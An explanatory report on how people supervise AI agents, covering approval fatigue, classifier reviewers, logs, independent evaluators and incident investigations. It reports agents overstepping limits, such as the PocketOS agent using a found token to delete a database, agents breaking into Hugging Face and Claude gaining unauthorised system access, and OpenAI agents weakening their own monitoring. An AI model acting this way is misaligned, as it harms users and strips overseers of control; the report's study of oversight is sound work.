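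Permissions can also fail when an agent finds a password or key that people have forgotten about. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was working in a test environment when its login details didn't match. According to *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), it then searched for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and used it to delete the database.

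An agent can also do unwanted things within its limits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and it changed others as well.

### Approving a plan or a single action

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. One reason may be that people have stronger opinions about plans. In about 400,000 sessions that Anthropic analysed for *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

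Most requests are harmless, so the 3% figure doesn't prove that people approve carelessly. To test whether they do, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so people protecting a real company database might do better.

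Approving agents' requests takes time and attention. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds". A third of survey respondents said they had become less careful about requests over time. One remedy, described in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, is to let users approve a type of action for the rest of a session. This reduces the number of requests, but a tired user may grant the wider permission just to make them stop.

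People also approve actions they can't judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request gave the user too little information, often because it showed a command but not which files the command would change. For example, a request to run `setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets any code in that file run.

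Clearer descriptions of an agent's actions probably help people supervise it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a short simulation of a day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, described in ordinary language, and seven went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven, a far higher share than that of dangerous commands refused by Anthropic's testers. But some of the seven were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, so people may have approved them because they liked the idea.

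Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. This postponed most decisions until the agent tried to act, and the group then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked only 40% of such actions. Yan did not assign all of the group's members at random, so the comparison is less reliable.

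*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that even a careful reader can miss a problem that isn't visible in a single action. A clerk at the furniture supplier might approve a reasonable-looking £400 credit without knowing that the agent has already credited the same hotel for the same chairs.

Asking for approval more often can make an agent less safe, according to *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026). Anthropic's test results show how. Suppose software shows people only a few highly suspicious actions, which include 60% of the dangerous ones. If people refuse 17% of the dangerous actions they see, they stop about 10% of all dangerous actions. If the software instead shows them every action and fatigue lowers their refusal rate to 5%, they stop only 5% of the dangerous actions.

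### Watching and interrupting

Many people stop approving an agent's individual actions as they gain experience. In Anthropic's February study, people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval for all actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work an agent does before it next stops), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

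Someone watching an agent sees a stream of commands, edits and written reasoning, and can step in at any point. Watching takes constant attention, but usually not for long, since the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

Anthropic also found signs of human involvement in 87% of its customers' tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. The share is lower on complex tasks partly because approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds.

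Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to actively monitoring the agent. The other possibility is that many of them have stopped checking. The rise in interruptions counts against this, but less than it first appears to:

- **Reasons for interrupting.** The most common reason was to give missing technical information or corrections, at 32%. Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14% because the user had enough help or wanted to take the next step personally.
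- **Different tasks.** Experienced users may give Claude harder work that needs more guidance, as Anthropic acknowledges.
- **Different people.** The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions by mid-February, someone had to average about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start.
- **A different way to object.** Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one, while someone who has switched approvals off has to interrupt.

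The two averages also don't show whether the people who approve everything are the ones who interrupt.

Later evidence suggests that each explanation is right for some people. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, and 70% said they pay more attention to important or risky work. But 40% let agents run with little active monitoring, and 32% watch less closely once an agent has proved reliable. By August 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off.

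Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents weakens the skills it requires. They draw on the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine does more of a job, its operator gets less practice and becomes less prepared for when it fails. If this is right, a programmer with 750 sessions may know more about how the agent behaves but less about the code it is changing. However, much of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation, and the February study didn't measure skill.

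The study shows that experienced users supervise differently, but not that they catch more harmful actions. Researchers could test this by planting a harmful action in automatically approved sessions and counting how many users interrupt in time.

The study's estimates of risk are also uncertain. Only 0.8% of the sampled tool calls appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 calls. Long coding jobs contribute many calls each, so the share could be higher among agents that do other work. Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 87% and 67% figures are upper bounds. But it missed any checks made later in customers' own software, and it couldn't reliably tell real actions from tests. The data covers only Anthropic's models, from late 2025 to early 2026. Anthropic also sells these agents, and it used the results to argue against rules that would require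 people to approve every action.

### When the agent stops to ask

If an agent stops to ask when it needs help, its user doesn't have to watch for that moment. In the February study, Claude Code stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
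|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

The user sees only the question and whatever background the agent provides. An agent that offers two ways to refund the hotel may not mention a third option, checking whether the supplier has already refunded it. An agent also won't ask about a mistake it hasn't noticed. The coding agent that blamed sales tax for the missing £800 had no reason to consult anyone before deleting the tax line.

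Even an agent that detects that something is missing may not ask for it. The PocketOS agent could have asked its user for the right login details but searched for a token instead. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, but cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

Every question also leaves the agent idle until somebody answers. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that agents at Anthropic spend more time waiting for people than working. He adds that the company's report on the subject doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

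### A second model as reviewer

A company can also have another model approve actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such system. Claude Code may read files and edit the ones in its project without review. Most other actions go to a *classifier*, a model that decides whether the user has authorised them.

The classifier gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous. It doesn't get the results of tool calls either, because these could contain planted instructions. A quick first check flags anything suspicious, and a slower second one reviews what the first flagged.

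In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

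In August 2026, Anthropic made this system the default for new sessions on several of its plans. When Anthropic ran the classifier on the dangerous commands from its experiment with 1,053 testers, it blocked 937, or 89%. It missed six of the 143 that the testers had refused. Combining the testers' refusals with the classifier's blocks would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. But Anthropic had earlier warned that the classifier could be worse for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

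OpenAI built a similar reviewer for actions outside Codex's sandbox. In Trębacz and colleagues' example, 720 of 10,000 actions would otherwise have needed a person's approval. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found another way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720.

The user no longer sees what the reviewer allowed, so the reviewer's mistakes can go unnoticed. Trębacz and colleagues found that testers could mislead the reviewer into approving commands. It also doesn't check actions inside the sandbox, and a model that hides its intentions could make a harmful request look ordinary. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring applied to them.

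Willison distrusts this kind of protection because a model may judge the same action differently from one time to the next. He prefers a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections. The two can work together, with the sandbox blocking most dangerous actions and the reviewer judging the exceptions.

Even an accurate model reviewer may not help much if a careless person makes the final decision. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model checked each action first and referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, but people still approved 46% of them.

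### Reading the record afterwards

A full log can show every command an agent ran and every file it opened. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 74% of respondents said they review an agent's changes by hand, and 67% said they check its logs or written reasoning. But 42% sometimes skip the reasoning because they are tired, short of time or overwhelmed by its length.

Reading everything an agent writes would take a long time. Claude Code writes about 2,400 words for each message from its user, according to Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions, which takes ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

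People don't always review the finished work either. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* looked at 230 agent-written code changes that software projects had accepted in May and June 2026, and found that 44% had no human reviewer on GitHub, the site that hosts the projects. The sample is small, and somebody may have read the code before submitting it.

Logs come too late to prevent harm, but they can show what needs repair and which permissions to change. They are less useful when an agent delegates work to other agents. One interviewee told Salerno and colleagues that you "can't really perceive" what these other agents are doing or what instructions they have. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out what led to an action, so a supervisor should trust the record of tool calls more than the agent's explanation of them.

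### One person and many agents

At Anthropic, agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour an employee worked by August 2026, Wilmers and colleagues report. How many agents one person can supervise depends on how long each agent works before it needs attention, w, and how long the person then spends on it, s. The most that one person can keep busy is

N = (w + s) / s

If an agent works for five minutes and then needs one minute of attention, a clerk at the furniture supplier can keep six agents busy. If a new model works twice as fast, the clerk can keep only three and a half busy, because the agents' questions come sooner but take just as long to answer.

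Suppose the supplier nevertheless puts the clerk in charge of ten agents that each take one action a minute, or 600 actions an hour in total. If the clerk spends ten seconds on each request and the actions fall into the same proportions as in OpenAI's example, the workload depends mainly on which actions the software sends for approval.

| What the clerk has to approve | Requests | Clerk's time per hour |
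|---|---|---|
| Every action | 600 an hour | 100 minutes |
| Actions outside the sandbox | 43 an hour | 7 minutes |
| Only cases in which the reviewer refuses an action and the agent finds no alternative | One every 5½ hours | 2 seconds |

The first arrangement is impossible. The last figure is misleadingly small, because a clerk who hasn't thought about an agent for five hours may need ten minutes to find out what it has been doing.

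The supplier could instead ask the clerk to approve only actions that nobody can undo. At the 0.8% rate from the February study, the clerk would review about five an hour, few enough to spend two minutes on each. But the software would have to identify these actions correctly, and somebody would still have to notice mistakes in the other actions before they could be repaired.

Running more agents also lets more dangerous actions through. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and a reviewing model misses 17% of those, ten agents will carry out a dangerous action about once every ten hours. A hundred agents will do so about once an hour, and the clerk will have no more time than before to notice.

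## What independent evaluators can check

A clerk at the furniture supplier can watch what an agent does with the supplier's own invoices, but can't see how the agent's model behaved in training, what it has done for other customers, or how often its developer's monitoring has missed something. The supplier has to trust the developer on these matters unless an independent evaluator has checked them.

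### What an outsider needs to see

An outsider needs five kinds of evidence to judge an agent. In the table below, the figures for 30 products come from Staufer and colleagues' AI Agent Index, a public database. The entry on monitoring refers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026).

| Evidence | What an outsider can check with it | What companies release |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Whether bad behaviour recurs when the situation changes | Customers can use released models, but not those a company keeps for itself |
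| The scaffold | What the agent can reach and what would stop it | Developers of 7 of the 30 products publish the code |
| Records of runs | What the agent did, step by step | 10 of the 30 products show users detailed records |
| Monitoring results | How much misbehaviour the company catches or misses | Anthropic publishes a description of its monitoring, with redactions |
| Incident reports | What has already gone wrong, and why | OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of some incidents |

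Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is not enough. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI had not released, so a test at release would have come too late. The risk also depends on a company's practices, such as whether it monitors every agent its staff use. Apollo Research carries out evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the Hugging Face case supports it.

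### The AI Agent Index

In the first edition of *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) found that developers described their agents' abilities in detail but gave limited information about safety. The 2025 edition, published in February 2026, covers fewer products in more depth.

Staufer and colleagues selected 30 products from 95 candidates. To qualify, an agent had to make at least three tool calls on its own, change things in its environment and handle a range of tasks. It also had to be on public sale or free to use, and usable without programming skills. It needed some sign of importance as well, such as heavy search traffic or a developer worth at least $1 billion.

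The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each product, or 1,350 in total, in documents, websites and demonstrations. A second person reviewed every entry. They then gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The researchers found no information for 17% of the entries overall and 56% of those about safety.

| Type of product | Number | Safety entries with no public information |
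|---|---|---|
| Platforms for automating business tasks | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Agents that operate a web browser | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat products with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |

Developers had disclosed no results from their own safety tests for 25 of the 30 products. Staufer and colleagues could document outside testing for only three. Only four products had a *system card*, a developer's account of tests and risks, that covered the agent and not only the model inside it. Claude Code was the only product with information on all eight safety topics, while Manus and Moonshot's agent each had information on one.

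The Index measures what companies disclose, and a company may test its agent carefully without publishing the results. An entry can also contain little detail. HubSpot, for instance, reports that an outside firm tried to break into Breeze, but gives no method or results. The researchers didn't test any of the products, and their data stops at the end of 2025.

### The terms of closer access

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's, but the arrangements that followed are quite different.

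Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR this access, and compared the evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Six METR staff have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require redactions. It gives its other evaluators less access and less freedom to publish.

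A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire. Two of the four described their terms in some detail, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
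|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Scope | The risks of Anthropic's models and its safety practices | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are |
| Access | Like an employee's | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and approved staff | A handful of models, selected tests and many records of runs |
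| What the company can keep out of the report | Some sensitive information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results about models used only inside OpenAI |

METR's agreement with OpenAI covers misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and METR can choose what to investigate within that run. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says this looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the programme but thinks it falls well short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

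Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, made a similar complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal messages. She values interviews because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators have overlooked. Apollo Research may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm it. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

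The ban on publishing results about internal models may matter more than the missing messages. If Transluce had studied the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, it could not have told the public what it found. It would have given its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of the company's managers but is still part of OpenAI's structure.

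### What METR found in Anthropic's risk report

Even limited access can change an evaluator's opinion. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. METR had agreed to the review before it received employee-like access. The older terms let Anthropic veto publication, but the company removed nothing.

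Anthropic argues that the risk was low because its models probably can't do serious harm unnoticed, severe misalignment running through all their behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped its tests, and its safeguards would probably limit any harm. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was also that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

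This agreement will therefore not last as models improve. A more capable model would remove the main reason for thinking the risk is low, but the same methods might still produce a reassuring report. The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. From these, the reviewers concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which readers of the public report alone could not have discovered.

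METR had reached a similar verdict in May on Anthropic's February report about the risk of AI automating research. METR (2026) accepted the report's conclusion partly because of its own tests of the model, and would probably have rejected it on Anthropic's evidence alone. One problem with that evidence was a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

Evaluators can also test a company's safeguards by attacking them, rather than relying on the company's description of them. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents, and a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found previously unknown vulnerabilities.

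### What redaction removes

METR had far more access for its next assessment, but could share less of what it saw. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimates, with substantial uncertainty, that the use of AI in research accounts for most of the increase.

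For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose how much they depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Readers can learn from this how much evidence is missing, but they can't judge that evidence for themselves. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. A second group of experts could be most useful when the evidence is this ambiguous, but other experts can see only METR's conclusion.

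*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what a company's own summary can leave out. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public statement was consistent with these figures, but most readers were unlikely to guess from it how close they were to two.

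In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

A committee of the British parliament then asked about the redactions. In a reply dated 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, declined to supply the full report or the omitted information. She said the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up, and she accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify. The concern about helping other developers is serious, since anyone who worries about AI speeding up its own development should not want to publish instructions. But the same details are valuable to Anthropic as trade secrets, so an outsider can't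 tell which reason decided a particular redaction. Showing the evidence to legislators in confidence would carry less risk of helping rivals than publishing it.

### Investigating incidents

After the attack on Hugging Face, METR proposed that AI companies log every case of serious misbehaviour by their agents and investigate the worst ones in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them. METR had already documented 44 incidents at four companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

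Investigators should establish what the agents did, which safeguards were active, and whether the agents deceived people or would have gone further in other circumstances. They should also look for the cause, for example by checking whether training had rewarded similar behaviour, and assess whether the company's planned changes would fix it. To do this, they need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. The most thorough approach is to retrain a model without part of the data and see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

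Only three investigators carried out the six-day outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Even so, Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) describes their report as far more revealing than OpenAI's, which had mostly confirmed what people already knew. But the public account of how training contributed to the attack still comes mainly from OpenAI.

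Preparing for an outside review can also uncover incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 records of runs and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. While gathering records for METR, Anthropic staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

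The UK's AI Security Institute was in a stronger position with Claude Mythos 5, because it had run the test itself and already had the records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Outsiders have no such records of what a company's agents do internally unless the company shares them.

### When the company sets the terms

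Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that accountants with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside. The comparison with bank examiners is also weak, because a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

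METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence, including once when the company could have blocked publication. But in all three reviews of the risk reports described here, it agreed that the risk was low. Nobody yet knows what Anthropic would do if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use, or how METR would behave if it might lose its access over such a finding.

Evaluators have tried to make the terms they work under public. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot and will report which of its access requests OpenAI approved or refused. It will also document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or refute in public. This would make it harder for a company to steer evaluators towards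 harmless questions, though the company would still write the claims. None of these measures gives an evaluator a right to continued access.

### Identifying agents in use

Evaluators inside an AI company can learn only a limited amount about agents that other people run. For example, if an unknown agent emails a furniture supplier to demand a credit on a hotel's behalf, the supplier needs to know whose agent it is and who is responsible if the claim is false.

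*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed identifiers for this purpose, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier shows the other party that it is dealing with an agent, and can include details such as who is responsible for the agent. Logs would let someone reconstruct events after an accident. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) added shared systems for tying agents to accountable people and for reporting incidents. If one agent claimed a refund for the same chairs from three suppliers, each supplier would see only one odd request, but a shared report could reveal the pattern.

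By the end of 2025, most agent products did little to identify themselves as AI. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing this by default for 21 of the 30 products they studied. The developers of seven products published stable technical details that websites could use to recognise their agents, while six products presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that a website could verify where they came from. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because its browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself.

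A signature proves which product sent a request, but not that the user authorised it. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can also leave out the identifier. Websites could refuse unidentified agents, though that would shut out some honest users too. Logs raise a privacy problem, because a complete record of an agent that reads someone's email contains the email.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It covers security, identity and ways for agents from different developers to work together. NIST also consulted the public on how to secure agents, and published a concept paper on applying existing identity and access standards to agents. NIST's standards are generally voluntary, so they could help the supplier recognise a hotel's agent if the hotel chooses to identify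 it, but could not help trace an agent whose owner wants to stay hidden.
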